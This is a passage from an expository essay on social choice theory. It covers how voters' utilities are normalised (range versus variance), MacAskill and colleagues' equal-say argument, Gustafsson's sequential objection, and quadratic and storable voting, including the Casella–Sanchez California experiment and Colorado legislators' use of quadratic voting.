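The broad version is much harder to apply, because it requires knowing where an option lies among all the options that could ever arise. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, since they want to define the right choice, not supply a practical procedure. That answer is less useful for elections, where officials need a procedure they can actually use to count the ballots.

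### Equal say and Sophie's lie

MacAskill and colleagues write mainly about people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Such a person can give each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and choose the option with the highest average value, weighting each theory by its credence. This method works like score voting, with each theory as a group of voters and its credence as the group's size.

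The choice of units can determine almost every result. Total utilitarianism values the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism values the average. If we choose units so that the two theories agree about a world with one inhabitant, the stakes in a world of billions are vastly higher under total utilitarianism, so it settles nearly every question about population, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. If the theories agree about a world with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants instead, average utilitarianism settles those questions. MacAskill and colleagues therefore propose a principle of equal say, on which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions.

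They use the principle to argue against range normalisation, with the example of Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. She has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism on which no outcome is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the difference between honesty and lying on the theory that forbids lying as large as the difference between the best and worst outcomes on the utilitarian theory.

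If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving a family of four accounts for only one five-billionth of the utilitarian range. Sophie must therefore tell the truth. MacAskill and colleagues say she would have to do so even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001 per cent. They find this result incredible.

The same thing can happen with 100 voters. If 99 of them reserve the ends of the scale for catastrophes and utopias, they will give lying and honesty almost the same score, and one voter who considers lying the worst possible act will outvote them.

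Range normalisation has this effect because it depends only on a voter's highest and lowest ratings. For example, Ann rates five options at 1 and five at 0, while Bob rates one at 1, one at 0 and eight at 0.5. Their ranges are equal, but Ann's standard deviation is 0.5 and Bob's is √0.05, or about 0.224. Equalising the variance therefore makes Bob's range 2.24 times Ann's. Equalising the mean absolute difference makes it 2.78 times Ann's, and equalising the absolute deviation from the median makes it five times Ann's. The other three rules leave the ranges equal.

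Bob's larger range makes up for his indifference between most pairs of options. Ten options form 45 pairs. Ann scores the two options differently in 25 of them, always by her full range. Bob does so in 17, but by his full range in only one. After variance normalisation, Ann has 25 gaps of 2, while Bob has one gap of 4.47 and 16 of 2.24. The squares of each voter's gaps add up to 100.

### Why variance?

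MacAskill and colleagues give a geometric argument for equal variance. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point, with its value for one option on the horizontal axis and its value for the other on the vertical axis. Theories that are indifferent between the options lie on the diagonal and have no effect on the choice. A theory with values of −4 and 1 lies about 3.5 units from the diagonal, while one with values of 3 and 4 lies about 0.7 units away. MacAskill and colleagues measure a theory's say by this distance, so giving every theory equal say means moving them all to the same distance from the diagonal.

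With *k* options the plot has *k* dimensions, and the indifferent point nearest to a theory has the theory's mean as each of its coordinates. The straight-line distance between them is the square root of the sum of (*u*(*y*) − mean)², which is the standard deviation multiplied by √*k*, so theories at equal distances must have equal variances. MacAskill and colleagues leave out the factor √*k*, which makes no difference when everyone rates the same options.

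Other measures of distance support other rules. If distance is the sum of the changes in all the coordinates, equal say requires equal absolute deviation from the median. If it is the largest change in any one coordinate, equal say requires equal range. MacAskill and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously the right measure. The argument therefore excludes the fixed-sum and mean-to-maximum rules, which no such distance yields, but it doesn't single out variance.

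Their other argument concerns a voter's power to change the result.

1. Suppose a group has provisional totals and adds a small amount of weight for one more voter.
2. The addition reverses the order of two options only if the provisional lead is smaller than her gap between them multiplied by that weight. The chance of a reversal is therefore proportional to her gap.
3. If equal say means an equal chance of changing the result, everyone's gaps must have the same average. That is the rule of mean absolute difference.
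4. But a reversal is also worth more to her when her gap is larger. Her expected gain is the chance of a reversal multiplied by the gap, so it is proportional to the square of the gap.
5. If equal say means an equal expected gain, everyone's squared gaps must have the same average, which is the same as equal variance.

MacAskill and colleagues find the version with expected gains more natural. Both versions assume complete ignorance about what everyone else wants, so every pair of options is equally likely to be close.

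In the running example, the squared gaps for a majority voter are 1 for A against B, 100 for A against C and 81 for B against C. For a minority voter they are 81, 1 and 100. Both sets add up to 182, so by this measure all the voters have an equal say, even though the 30 minority voters get their way. This helps answer the argument from equal standing, that counting strength gives some voters more power than others. Each minority voter uses 81 of her 182 units on the choice between A and B, while each majority voter uses only one.

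The majority can object that C never had a chance, so nearly all of the majority's say went into contests it was certain to win. The assumption of ignorance leaves this out. Once the voters know that only A and B are serious options, giving each voter an equal say over all the pairs leaves those in the majority with much less say than those in the minority over the choice between A and B.

### From theories to people

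MacAskill and colleagues claim in their abstract that variance normalisation gives an equal say to "all individuals or theories". Some of the reasoning applies better to individuals than to theories. Critics of equal say observe that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so if a theory implies that a great deal is at stake, we should represent it that way. This objection doesn't apply to equal say for people, because a member of a group can reasonably complain if someone else's preferences always outweigh hers.

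Sophie's case changes when we replace theories with voters. The result is so hard to accept partly because she thinks the ban on lying is almost certainly false. A lone voter who condemns lying isn't improbable in the way a theory can be, and has as good a claim to be heard as anyone else. If that voter's victory is still wrong, it must be because of what the other 99 voters lose.

MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three purposes that normalisation could serve, without choosing between them. It could describe how strongly people really feel compared with one another, correct for real differences so that a utility monster doesn't decide everything, or supply a common scale where no true comparison exists. They suggest that some people understand score voting in the third way. The first is hard to believe of people, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if everyone's preferences had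 the same variance, so the case for normalising people's utilities has to rest on fairness or on the lack of anything better.

People also differ from theories because they can lie. Leicht dismisses strategic voting among theories because a theory has no wish to win, but voters do. If one of the 70 reports 10 for A, 5 for C and 0 for B, her gap between A and B after variance normalisation rises from 0.22 to 2.45, which is more than the 2.00 of an honest minority voter. Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports a result by Cotton-Barratt that variance normalisation resists lying in certain circumstances, if the liar doesn't know what the others want. The normalisation works like a limited budget of squared points, so a bigger gap in one contest leaves less for others. This discourages exaggeration only if the voter cares about those other contests and thinks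 they might be close.

### Duplicates and weights

Variance depends on how many options there are of each kind, so adding copies of the winning option can make it lose. Suppose the strong minority has 12 members and the majority has 88. With A, B and C on the ballot, variance normalisation elects B, because everyone has the same standard deviation and 12 gaps of nine outweigh 88 gaps of one. Adding two duplicates of B lowers the majority's standard deviation to 3.72 and raises the minority's to 4.66. A's lead among the majority is then 88 / 3.72, or 23.7, and B's lead among the minority is 108 / 4.66, or 23.2, so A wins.

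Range normalisation avoids this, since a copy can't change anyone's best or worst option. Armstrong, who worked on the problem with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, compared five rules and found that duplicates affected all of them except range normalisation. He doubts that the worst possible outcome should matter so much, because that invites extortion, but he concludes that range normalisation, the simplest of the five, has the best formal properties.

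He also worries about irrelevant information. Suppose people choose between plans that can specify one response to a proposal in blue ink and another to the same proposal in black. If the colours are equally likely and all plans have equal weight, each plan's value is the average of two independent choices. This halves the variance on that issue, so rescaling multiplies the gaps of a voter who cares only about that issue by 1.41. Her say increases compared with that of people who care about something else, even though nobody cares about the ink. The problem matters less when voters rate a short list of candidates than when they rate complex plans.

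The usual remedy is to weight the options. If someone divides "tell a lie" into "tell a lie today" and "tell a lie tomorrow", each half gets half the original weight and the variance stays the same. MacAskill and colleagues take the weights from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the credences she would have before any evidence. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, finds it implausible that what she should do now depends on the credences she once had. He adds that the weights help when an option is split but not when a real duplicate is added, because the original keeps its full weight. He also cites a review in which Pivato complains that MacAskill and colleagues never justify their weights.

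The weights can decide Sophie's case too, because variance normalisation avoids the incredible result only if lies are common enough among her options. Suppose the standard deviation of her options on the utilitarian theory equals 100 lives, so saving four people is worth 0.04 standard deviations. If half of her options by weight involve a lie, the absolute theory's gap between honesty and lying is 2 standard deviations. At 1 per cent credence this counts for 0.02, less than the 0.0396 in favour of lying, so she may save her family. If only one option in a hundred by weight involves a lie, the gap is about 10 standard deviations and counts for 0.10, so she must tell the truth.

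With voters, someone must also decide whose prior supplies the weights. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people who disagree about probabilities already need one agreed set before anyone can combine their preferences coherently, so normalising adds no new difficulty. But someone has to choose that set, and the example with 12 voters shows that the choice may determine the winner.

### Options that nobody can have

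Two people want the same things from their government, and both assign those outcomes utilities from 0 to 1. One of them also wants the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars, which is worth nine units to her. Over all possible outcomes, her utilities have a range of 10 and the other person's have a range of 1. Range normalisation therefore gives her a tenth of the other person's influence on every question the government can affect. Variance normalisation is only slightly better, giving her about a ninth if odd and even are equally likely and half of the government outcomes are worth 0 and half are worth 1.

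Arrow criticised range normalisation because its results change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. *Quantifying Inefficiency* quotes his verdict, "extremely unsatisfactory", and proposes an alternative. It takes each person's maximum and minimum only over the Pareto frontier, the set of options and lotteries that nobody could improve on for one person without making another worse off. If max* and min* are those limits, the rescaled utility of *x* is

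(*u*(*x*) − min*) / (max* − min*).

The rule then ranks options by the average of these numbers. An option is dominated if some alternative is better for at least one person and equally good for everyone else. Adding or removing a dominated option does not change how the rule ranks the others.

This solves the case of the stars. If nobody else cares about their number, every outcome with an even number is dominated by an otherwise identical outcome with an odd number. Only outcomes with odd numbers remain on the frontier, so her wish for an odd number no longer widens her range. It would do so again if somebody else wanted an even number.

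But the running example shows a drawback of the proposal. Everyone thinks C is worse than both A and B, so C isn't on the frontier and A wins, just as it did without C on the menu. Ignoring dominated options prevents people from manipulating the result by adding them, but it also discards any information in how voters score them.

Another approach is to calibrate everyone's scale on something familiar. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a commenter suggests giving a dollar the same value under every theory, or using a small share of everything one owns in case some theory attaches no value to money. Since most decisions concern small changes, this keeps remote possibilities from setting the scale. When used to compare people rather than theories, though, it amounts to measuring preferences by willingness to pay. A rich person will give up more dollars than a poor one for something that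 matters equally to both, so the rich person's preferences would count for more.

### Differences in what people have at stake

The most serious objection to normalisation is that it erases real differences in how much voters have at stake. One voter may need the only clinic that treats her disease, while the worst that any option would do to another is make his walk to work slightly longer. If each prefers some options to others, range normalisation gives their scores the same range, and variance normalisation gives them the same variance. The argument from equal interests required equal weight for interests of equal size, but normalisation gives each person equal weight, whatever the size of their interests.

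The objection is weaker for moral theories, because it is unclear what evidence could show that one theory has larger units than another. Gustafsson compares utilitarianism with an amplified version that ranks everything the same way but makes every difference larger. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both versions equally, so he sees no reason to believe one more than the other. We do have evidence about people, such as what they will sacrifice, how they react to losing and whether their health depends on the result, but a normalised total leaves it out.

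Leicht tries to keep some of the difference in stakes between theories. He divides each theory's values by their sum without first setting the worst option to zero. In his example, one world contains a trillion people with 100 units of well-being each, and another contains a hundred people with 101 each. If each theory distributes 100 points, total utilitarianism gives almost all of them to the larger world, while average utilitarianism gives about 50 to each. Total utilitarianism therefore has far more influence on the choice, which is appropriate if more is at stake under that theory.

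This works only if the utilities have a meaningful zero. Utilities derived from choices between gambles have no natural zero, so we can add 100 to each minority voter's utilities without changing what she prefers. Her utilities for A, B and C are then 101, 110 and 100. Under Leicht's formula, her gap between A and B shrinks from 9/11 of the fixed sum to 9/311, and A wins.

The broad version of normalisation partly answers this by equalising what people have at stake across all the decisions they might face, while letting one voter have much more at stake than another in any single decision. The patient can then win the vote on the clinic and defer to others on bus routes. But a poor or disabled person may have more at stake in nearly every decision, and would still get no more say overall. People who value equal interests have good reason to reject that consequence, though it will be acceptable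 to those who value equal standing.

### Gustafsson's sequential argument

Gustafsson argues that normalising within each decision can lead to a plan that is worse by every standard the decision-maker takes seriously. Someone finds two theories equally likely and is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one of them to 60 per cent. She will then choose between Up and Down, and her options will have these values:

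| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| The theory that the paper supports (60 per cent) | 5 | 4 |
| The other theory (40 per cent) | 1 | 4 |

With two options, range and variance normalisation both pick the option that is better according to the theory with the higher credence, so she will choose Up whichever theory the paper supports. If either theory is true, the paper has a 60 per cent chance of supporting it. Before she reads the paper, always choosing Up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 by that theory's standard, while always choosing Down has a value of 4. So by both theories' standards, her plan is worse than always choosing Down. This conclusion doesn't depend on comparing one theory's units with the other's.

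The stakes in this example depend on the paper's contents, which may seem odd. Gustafsson gives a longer example in which chance decides, independently of the paper, which choice she faces. With the same credences, normalisation leads to a plan worth 5.3 on both theories, although another plan is worth 6 on both.

Suppose a group of 100 people holds ten votes between Up and Down. In each vote, Up gives 60 members a utility of 5 and the rest 1, while Down gives everyone 4. If each member is in the majority six times, choosing Up every time gives each of them a total of 34, and choosing Down every time gives each of them 40. Narrow normalisation chooses Up all ten times, which leaves all 100 members worse off by their own standards than if it had chosen Down.

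One reply is to adopt the best plan at the start and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that a person who did so would have to ignore the evidence in the paper, and that the starting point has no special authority later on. Both objections are weaker for the group of voters, who can agree on a package of ten decisions without ignoring any evidence. The other reply is to normalise over all possible options. But on some theories, including total utilitarianism, value has no upper limit, so there is no best option and the variance may be undefined. The weights of MacAskill and colleagues are meant to prevent this, but Gustafsson rejects them for the reasons above.

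He concedes that any fixed exchange rate between theories, even an arbitrary one, avoids the problem. The same holds for voters. If a point keeps its meaning from one vote to the next, honest score voting picks Down by 400 to 340 every time. A group may therefore do better to keep one rough comparison than to recalculate everyone's scale for each decision.

### Guarantees for normalised utilities

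Researchers in computational social choice, which studies voting with the tools of computer science, often prove upper bounds on a voting rule's distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the rule delivers. Many of these proofs assume that utilities are normalised, typically so that each person's utilities add up to 1.

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons for normalising utilities. Normalisation makes the result independent of anyone's choice of units, gives each person an equal say and stops people from dominating the outcome by multiplying all their numbers. It also makes the proofs possible, since a useful bound is unlikely when one person's utilities can be arbitrarily large. Critics can reply that the guarantee holds only for the normalised numbers and still depends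 on comparing one person's utility with another's.

Aziz answers that every such guarantee implies another one that needs no comparison between people. Suppose a rule picks an option with at least a fraction *α* of the highest normalised total. Then no alternative is so good that it would still be better for someone and worse for nobody if we multiplied everyone's utility from it by *α*. Otherwise, *α* times that alternative's total would exceed the chosen option's total, which contradicts the guarantee. The conclusion still holds if we multiply any person's utilities by a positive number, because it only compares each person's utilities with her own. It therefore holds for people's real utilities, whatever their units, although it needs a meaningful zero.

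In the running example, the normalised totals are 73 for A and 93 for B, so A achieves about 78 per cent of the maximum. Therefore, no alternative would be better than A for someone and worse for nobody if everyone's utility from that alternative were cut by 22 per cent. But A is the favourite of 70 voters and B of the other 30, so even without a cut, no alternative to either is better for someone and worse for nobody. Aziz's guarantee rules out C, which everyone likes least, but gives no reason to choose B over A.

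## Giving each voter a limited stock of votes

Normalising people's utilities requires knowing what they are. A voting rule can achieve much the same effect without that knowledge by giving every voter an equal stock of votes to divide among several questions. A voter who puts many votes on one question has fewer left for the others, so the way she divides them shows which questions matter most to her.

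### Cumulative and storable votes

The simplest rule of this kind is cumulative voting, in which each voter gets as many votes as there are seats to fill and may put several on one candidate. Suppose 100 voters are filling three seats. A minority of 30 can put all 90 of its votes on one candidate. The other 70 voters have 210 votes, enough to give three candidates only 70 each, so the minority wins a seat. If voters could give each candidate only one vote, the minority's candidate would lose to all three of the majority's by 70 to 30.

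Cumulative voting helps a large enough minority, whether or not its members feel strongly. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) list it among the remedies for the tyranny of the majority that they think "badly misfire".

The economist Alessandra Casella applied a similar idea to separate yes-or-no questions. In her system of storable votes, each voter has a fixed total and chooses how many to cast on each question. Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, use a simple version for referendums. Each voter casts one regular vote on every question and adds a single bonus vote to one question of her choice. One bonus vote is enough because, in a large electorate with independent preferences, a voter with several would do best to put them all on the same question.

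Casella and Sanchez give a formula for how much the bonus vote helps. It compares the expected gain over tossing a coin with the gain that majority rule achieves. If there are *K* questions and the bonus counts as much as a regular vote, the ratio is

(*K* × *m* + *M*) / ((*K* + 1) × *m*),

where *m* is the average strength of a preference and *M* is the average strength of a voter's strongest preference. With four questions and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, *m* is 0.5 and *M* is 0.8, so the gain is 12 per cent larger than under majority rule. The formula assumes that neither side of a question tends to feel more strongly than the other. It therefore doesn't cover the running example.

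### Why the price is the square

When each vote uses up the same amount of a voter's stock, she has no reason to spread her votes across questions. The expected gain from a vote is the chance that it changes the result multiplied by her gap on that question. If the chance is the same on every question, she can expect to gain most by putting all her votes on the question with her largest gap, whether her gaps are 9 and 1 or 5 and 4.

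A limited stock of votes can lead to a bad decision on a question that most people care about slightly less than another. Suppose each voter has ten votes for two questions. On the first, 70 voters prefer A to B by four points and 30 prefer B to A by five. On the second, the options differ by five points for the 70 and by four for the 30. If everyone spends all ten votes on the question they care about more, the 30 spend theirs on B and the 70 spend none on A. B wins by 300 votes to 0, although A has the higher total utility, by 280 points to 150.

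Quadratic voting makes each extra vote on the same question cost more than the last. A voter pays *v*² credits for *v* votes, so the first vote costs one credit, the second costs three more and the third another five. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, show why the price should be the square. Let *u* be the value in credits that a voter puts on getting her way, and *p* the chance that one more vote changes the result. Her *v* votes bring an expected gain of *p* × *u* × *v*. Once she has *v* votes, the next costs about 2*v* credits, so she stops buying when

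2*v* = *p* × *u*, which is the same as *v* = *p* × *u* / 2.

If *p* is the same for everyone, a voter with nine times the gap buys nine times as many votes, and the side with the larger total gap wins. Under other pricing rules, votes are not proportional to the gap. If *v* votes cost *v* to the power *a*, the number a voter buys is proportional to *u* to the power 1 / (*a* − 1). For gaps of 9 and 1, this gives the following results.

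| Price of *v* votes | Votes from a voter with a gap of 9 for each vote from a voter with a gap of 1 | Share the minority must exceed to win |
|---|---|---|
| *v* to the power 1.5 | 81 | 1.2% |
| *v*² | 9 | 10% |
| *v*³ | 3 | 25% |
| *v*⁴ | 2.1 | 32.5% |

Only the square gives the 10 per cent threshold at which the minority's total gap overtakes the majority's. As the exponent *a* rises, everyone buys nearly the same number of votes, as under majority rule. As *a* falls towards 1, the voter with the strongest preference comes to decide alone. Giving everybody an equal stock limits this danger, since nobody can spend more than her own, so Lalley and Weyl overstate it when they argue that storable votes lead to such a dictatorship because their price is linear. The main problem with a linear price is that voters abandon questions, as the 70 abandoned A.

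The derivation assumes that all voters agree on *p* and that *p* stays the same however many votes they buy. In a separate model of a single decision between two options, Lalley and Weyl find that this is approximately true for almost everyone in a large electorate, and that the loss of welfare typically shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of voters. Casella and Sanchez point out that no comparable analysis exists for several questions at once, and they doubt that the assumption would hold exactly.

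Lalley and Weyl also assume that society considers the distribution of credits fair, and they define the best outcome as the one with the highest total value in credits. Their theorem shows that voting adds up those values correctly when each voter uses credits equal to the square of the number of votes they cast, but it doesn't show that a credit represents the same amount of interest for each person.

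### Two questions and 82 credits

Suppose the 100 voters choose between A and B and, in a separate vote, between two new options, G and H. The 70 prefer A to B by one point and G to H by nine. The 30 prefer B to A by nine and H to G by one. Majority rule selects A and G, which the 70 prefer.

Now give each voter 82 credits for the two questions together. Casella and Sanchez derive how she should spend a fixed budget. She does best when one more credit would bring the same expected gain on either question, which requires votes in proportion to her gaps. If *g* is her gap on a question and *S* is the sum of her squared gaps on all the questions, she should cast

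*v* = *g* × √(budget / *S*).

Here *S* is 1² + 9² = 82 for every voter, so everyone casts one vote on one question and nine on the other.

| | Votes from the 70 | Votes from the 30 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70 for A | 270 for B | B |
| G against H | 630 for G | 30 for H | G |

Each group wins the question it cares about. Compared with majority rule, each of the 70 loses one point and each of the 30 gains nine, so the total rises by 200.

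But suppose the 30 have a gap of nine on both questions. Casting nine votes on each would take 162 credits, which is more than they have, so they cast √41, or about 6.4, on each. They still get B, by 192 votes to 70, and lose the second question by 630 to 192. Their preference for B is as strong as before, but they cast 29 per cent fewer votes for it because they also care strongly about the second question. If the group had 12 members instead of 30, the other 88 voters would defeat B by 88 votes to 77, even though the 12 have the larger total gap on that question, at 108 points to 88.

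The budget can also make weak preferences look strong. If the 30 had a gap of only 0.1 on each question, they would again cast 6.4 votes on each and win B by 192 to 70, although their total gap would be three points against the majority's 70. An equal budget measures how strongly a voter feels about one question compared with another, but not how much she has at stake overall.

### The link with variance

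Variance normalisation has the same limitation because it is equivalent to a squared budget. Each pair of answers can count as a single option, which gives four options, such as A with G. For a member of the majority, winning a question puts her half the gap above her average on that question, and losing puts her half the gap below. The four options therefore lie 5, 4, −4 and −5 points from her mean, and the variance is 20.5, a quarter of 82. With any number of separate questions, the variance over all combinations of answers is a quarter of the sum of the squared gaps, so giving everyone the same sum of squared votes also gives everyone the same variance.

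The equivalence also holds for a single election with several options, if voters may cast positive or negative votes on each option and the square of each number is deducted from their stock. When all ties are equally likely, the value of a vote for an option is proportional to the option's utility minus the voter's mean utility across the options. For one of the 70 voters in the original election between A, B and C, the best votes are in the ratio 11 to 8 to −19. These votes are honest because her utilities for A, B and C differ from her mean in the same ratio.

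Abram Demski writes in *Comparing Utilities* (2020) that variance normalisation gives voters no reason to lie if they agree on how probable the different outcomes are. These probabilities set how much each option contributes to the variance, so if voters disagree about them, no single way of calculating the variance makes honesty best for everyone.

Even shared beliefs about who can win don't protect a minority with strong preferences. If everyone knows that C can't win, votes on C are wasted, so each voter puts half her credits towards her favourite and half against its rival. Every voter has the same gap between A and B, so A, the majority's favourite, wins. Leaving C out when calculating the variance removes the need for false reports, but it also brings back majority rule.

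Demski reports that Jameson Quinn, whose simulations of voting rules were discussed earlier, strongly warned him against variance normalisation. Quinn said that voters' beliefs about an election differ widely in practice, and that quadratic voting encourages a particularly bad kind of strategic voting. Demski did not fully understand the reasons, but concluded that range normalisation was probably better in practice. When voters exaggerate, range normalisation turns into approval voting, which he considers a good rule.

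Giving voters a limited stock of votes can elect an option that almost everyone thinks is terrible. Suppose 50 voters prefer A, 50 prefer B, and all of them think C is terrible but has no chance. Each spends their whole budget supporting their favorite and opposing its rival, so the votes cancel out and all three options total zero. One more voter who likes C can then elect it. Under score voting, the same 100 voters would give A and B 500 points each and C none, so C could not win. This problem doesn't arise when each question has only two answers, which is the setting Lalley and Weyl had in mind.

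### Experiments and the California propositions

In laboratory tests, people seem to grasp the basic idea without calculating the best strategy. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that participants cast more votes on decisions that mattered more to them, though not the numbers that theory predicted. The results were still almost as efficient as predicted. Lalley and Weyl report that participants in quadratic voting experiments bought votes roughly in proportion to how much they cared about the outcome, with some noise.

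Casella and Sanchez tested both rules on real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the November ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teacher tenure and public votes on large bonds. Participants said how they would vote on each proposition, then divided 100 points among the four according to importance.

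The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of the two rules. After they removed unusable responses, 306 people had a bonus vote to place and 313 used a simplified form of quadratic voting. The second group could cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5 or one with a weight of 2. The squared weights in each option add up to between 4 and 4.5, which is close to giving every voter the same fixed total of squared weights. To encourage participants to take the vote seriously, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

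Each of the four propositions had the same result under the new rules as under majority rule. The closest was the immigration proposal, which failed by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. Since four results are weak evidence of how the rules usually perform, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each group of participants and counted the votes again. They measured efficiency as in the earlier simulations, where 0 per cent means random decisions and 100 per cent means that the side with more points wins every proposition.

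| Averages over four models of how people vote | Bonus vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Electorates with at least one minority victory | 35% | 30% |
| Efficiency of the rule | 85% | 98% |
| Efficiency of majority rule in the same sample | 71% | 94% |

Both rules did better than majority rule on average, but the differences in efficiency were not statistically significant. Majority rule also left little room for improvement, especially in the quadratic group. Minorities sometimes won when they should not have. When Casella and Sanchez used the participants' actual ballots, the bonus vote lowered the total number of points in 28 per cent of the electorates where it produced a minority victory, and quadratic voting did so in 36 per cent of the electorates where it produced one.

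The problem was partly that participants concentrated their votes too much. Forty per cent chose the single heaviest vote, whereas only 24 per cent should have, judging by their own points. Quadratic voting performed better in the simulations when Casella and Sanchez added a compulsory regular vote on each proposition, because this limited the damage.

Everyone had the same 100 points, so the study can test whether a budget of votes reproduces people's priorities among four questions, but not whether it serves those with the most at stake.

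Researchers have also used quadratic voting in opinion surveys, where respondents spend credits instead of ticking "agree" or "strongly agree". Lalley and Weyl say that the first studies, including one by Quarfoot and colleagues in 2017, found significant improvements over existing ways of asking about preferences. Like the experimental ballots in France, though, these surveys don't show how people would behave if the result were binding.

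### Colorado's legislators

In 2019 Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting to set spending priorities. According to The Colorado Sun (2019), more than 100 bills costing over $120 million in total were competing for about $40 million. The year before, each House Democrat had cast 15 votes for 15 bills, which produced what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. Quadratic voting separated the bills more clearly. A bill on the gender pay gap came first, and health care took five of the top ten places.

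Two of the session's most important measures, referendums on sports betting and on ending taxpayer refunds, received fewer votes. Hansen said this was because his colleagues saw no point in using votes on bills that would be funded anyway. If he was right, the totals measured the strength of legislators' support for each bill multiplied by the chance that a vote would matter, as the theory predicts when some contests look closer than others. This does no harm if everyone judges the chances correctly, but a bill can fail if its supporters wrongly think it is safe.

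It is hard to tell whether the method improved the final decisions. Party leaders still had a large say in which bills got money, and Hansen thought that many of the funded bills would have got it under any procedure. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead, which Senator Rachel Zenzinger found simpler. The two chambers' lists aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because House members mostly chose bills from their own chamber and may not have known the Senate's bills well.

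House members voted anonymously, which Hansen hoped would free them from political pressure. RadicalxChange, the organisation that ran the vote, destroyed the individual records after adding up the totals. Denver District Court's *Order Re* (2024), issued in January, describes quadratic voting as lawful and useful in itself, but holds that the anonymous version broke the state's open meetings law because citizens are entitled to know how their representatives help shape policy.

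Accounts differ on what happened next. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) reports that the same survey continued in April, with each lawmaker's votes made public. *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* (Goodland, 2024) reports that a new process had replaced the quadratic one.

Taiwan has used quadratic voting in its Presidential Hackathon, a government competition for public-service projects, where members of the public spread credits across the entries. Without a parallel vote under another rule, the totals can't show whether the credits changed which projects won.

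### Collusion, wealth and the agenda

Each extra vote on a question takes more credits than the last, which gives people a reason to trade votes. Suppose Ann cares only about A against B, Bob cares only about G against H, and each has 82 credits. Alone, each can cast about 9.1 votes on the question they care about. If both split their credits equally between the two questions, each casts about 6.4 votes on each question. Ann's and Bob's favourite options then get about 12.8 votes each, 41 per cent more than before, and neither voter spends any extra credits. A larger group with as many questions as members could multiply its power by the square root of its size. If every vote took the same number of credits, such a deal would gain them nothing.

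A secret ballot is one defence, because once Ann has promised to help Bob, she does better to spend all her credits on her own question, and he can't catch her. Public ballots of the kind the Denver court required remove that protection, though legislators bargain over their votes anyway. In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (2015), Weyl examined how well the rule withstands such problems. Lalley and Weyl summarise his results as showing that collusion and imperfectly rational voting rarely cause more than a small loss of welfare. They add that the best-known alternative, a payment system that goes back to the economist William Vickrey, can fail when even a very small group colludes. Weyl's results are encouraging, but they rest on approximations, and he is one of the method's inventors.

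Lalley and Weyl (2014) originally had voters buy votes with real money and returned the proceeds to the participants. Like any measure of willingness to pay, this favours the rich. If a dollar matters a tenth as much to a rich voter as to a poorer one who cares equally about the outcome, the rich voter will buy ten times as many votes. Sharing the proceeds equally doesn't fix this, because a dollar still matters less to her when she decides how many votes to buy.

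In their later version, Lalley and Weyl answer the objection by giving everyone an equal number of artificial credits that can't be exchanged for money. This removes the advantage of wealth, but also the only way for a voter to show that she has more at stake overall than other people do. Her credits can show only how much she cares about each issue relative to the others.

Whoever controls the agenda can exploit a fixed budget too. Suppose someone who wants A adds a third question, whether to close a school that matters enormously to the 30 and not at all to the 70. If the 30 have a gap of 40 points on the school and divide their 82 credits honestly, each has only about two votes left for B. They save the school without opposition, but A beats B 70 votes to 60. Separate majority votes don't have this weakness, because adding a question doesn't change the votes on the others.

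The 30 could spend only a few credits on the school if they knew that nobody else wanted to close it, but people who fear losing a school may not want to take that risk. It is safer to prevent anyone with an interest in the result from setting the agenda, for instance by requiring a petition before a question can go on the ballot. Giving voters a stock of credits that lasts for many decisions, as Lalley and Weyl propose, makes any one added question less damaging. But a group that has to defend itself repeatedly will run short of credits for everything else.

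## Medians and other caps on one voter's influence

A stock of votes limits what a voter can do across several questions. The way a rule combines scores can also limit what she can do to a single option. Her influence on an option is defined here as the largest change in its result that she can cause by changing only her own score.

When everyone rates every option, score voting gives the same winner whether we compare totals or means. A trimmed mean drops an equal number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, while a median uses only the middle one or two. The table compares the effects of these methods with 100 voters. Scores run from 0 to 10 except in the first row.

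| Result for an option | Largest change one voter can cause |
|---|---|
| Mean, with no limit on scores | Unlimited |
| Mean | 0.1 |
| Mean without the 10 highest and 10 lowest scores | 0.125 |
| Mean without the 30 highest and 30 lowest scores | 0.25 |
| Median (the mean of the two middle scores) | 5 |

On a bounded scale, trimming raises the maximum influence one voter can have, because the average is taken over fewer scores. That influence is greatest when the other voters split between 0 and 10. If 50 of 101 voters give a 0 and another 50 give a 10, the last voter can set the median anywhere on the scale.

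Usually, though, one voter can't move a median. In the running example, no single voter among the 100 can change A's median of 10. Trimming and medians are most useful when the scale has no limits. A voter who writes a million can raise the mean of 100 scores by about 10,000, but a trimmed mean stays within the range of the other voters' scores.

### Trimming away the strong minority

In the running example, the 70 voters give A a 10 and B a 9, and the 30 voters give A a 1 and B a 10. The winner depends on how many scores we trim.

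| Scores dropped at each end | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 9.3 | B |
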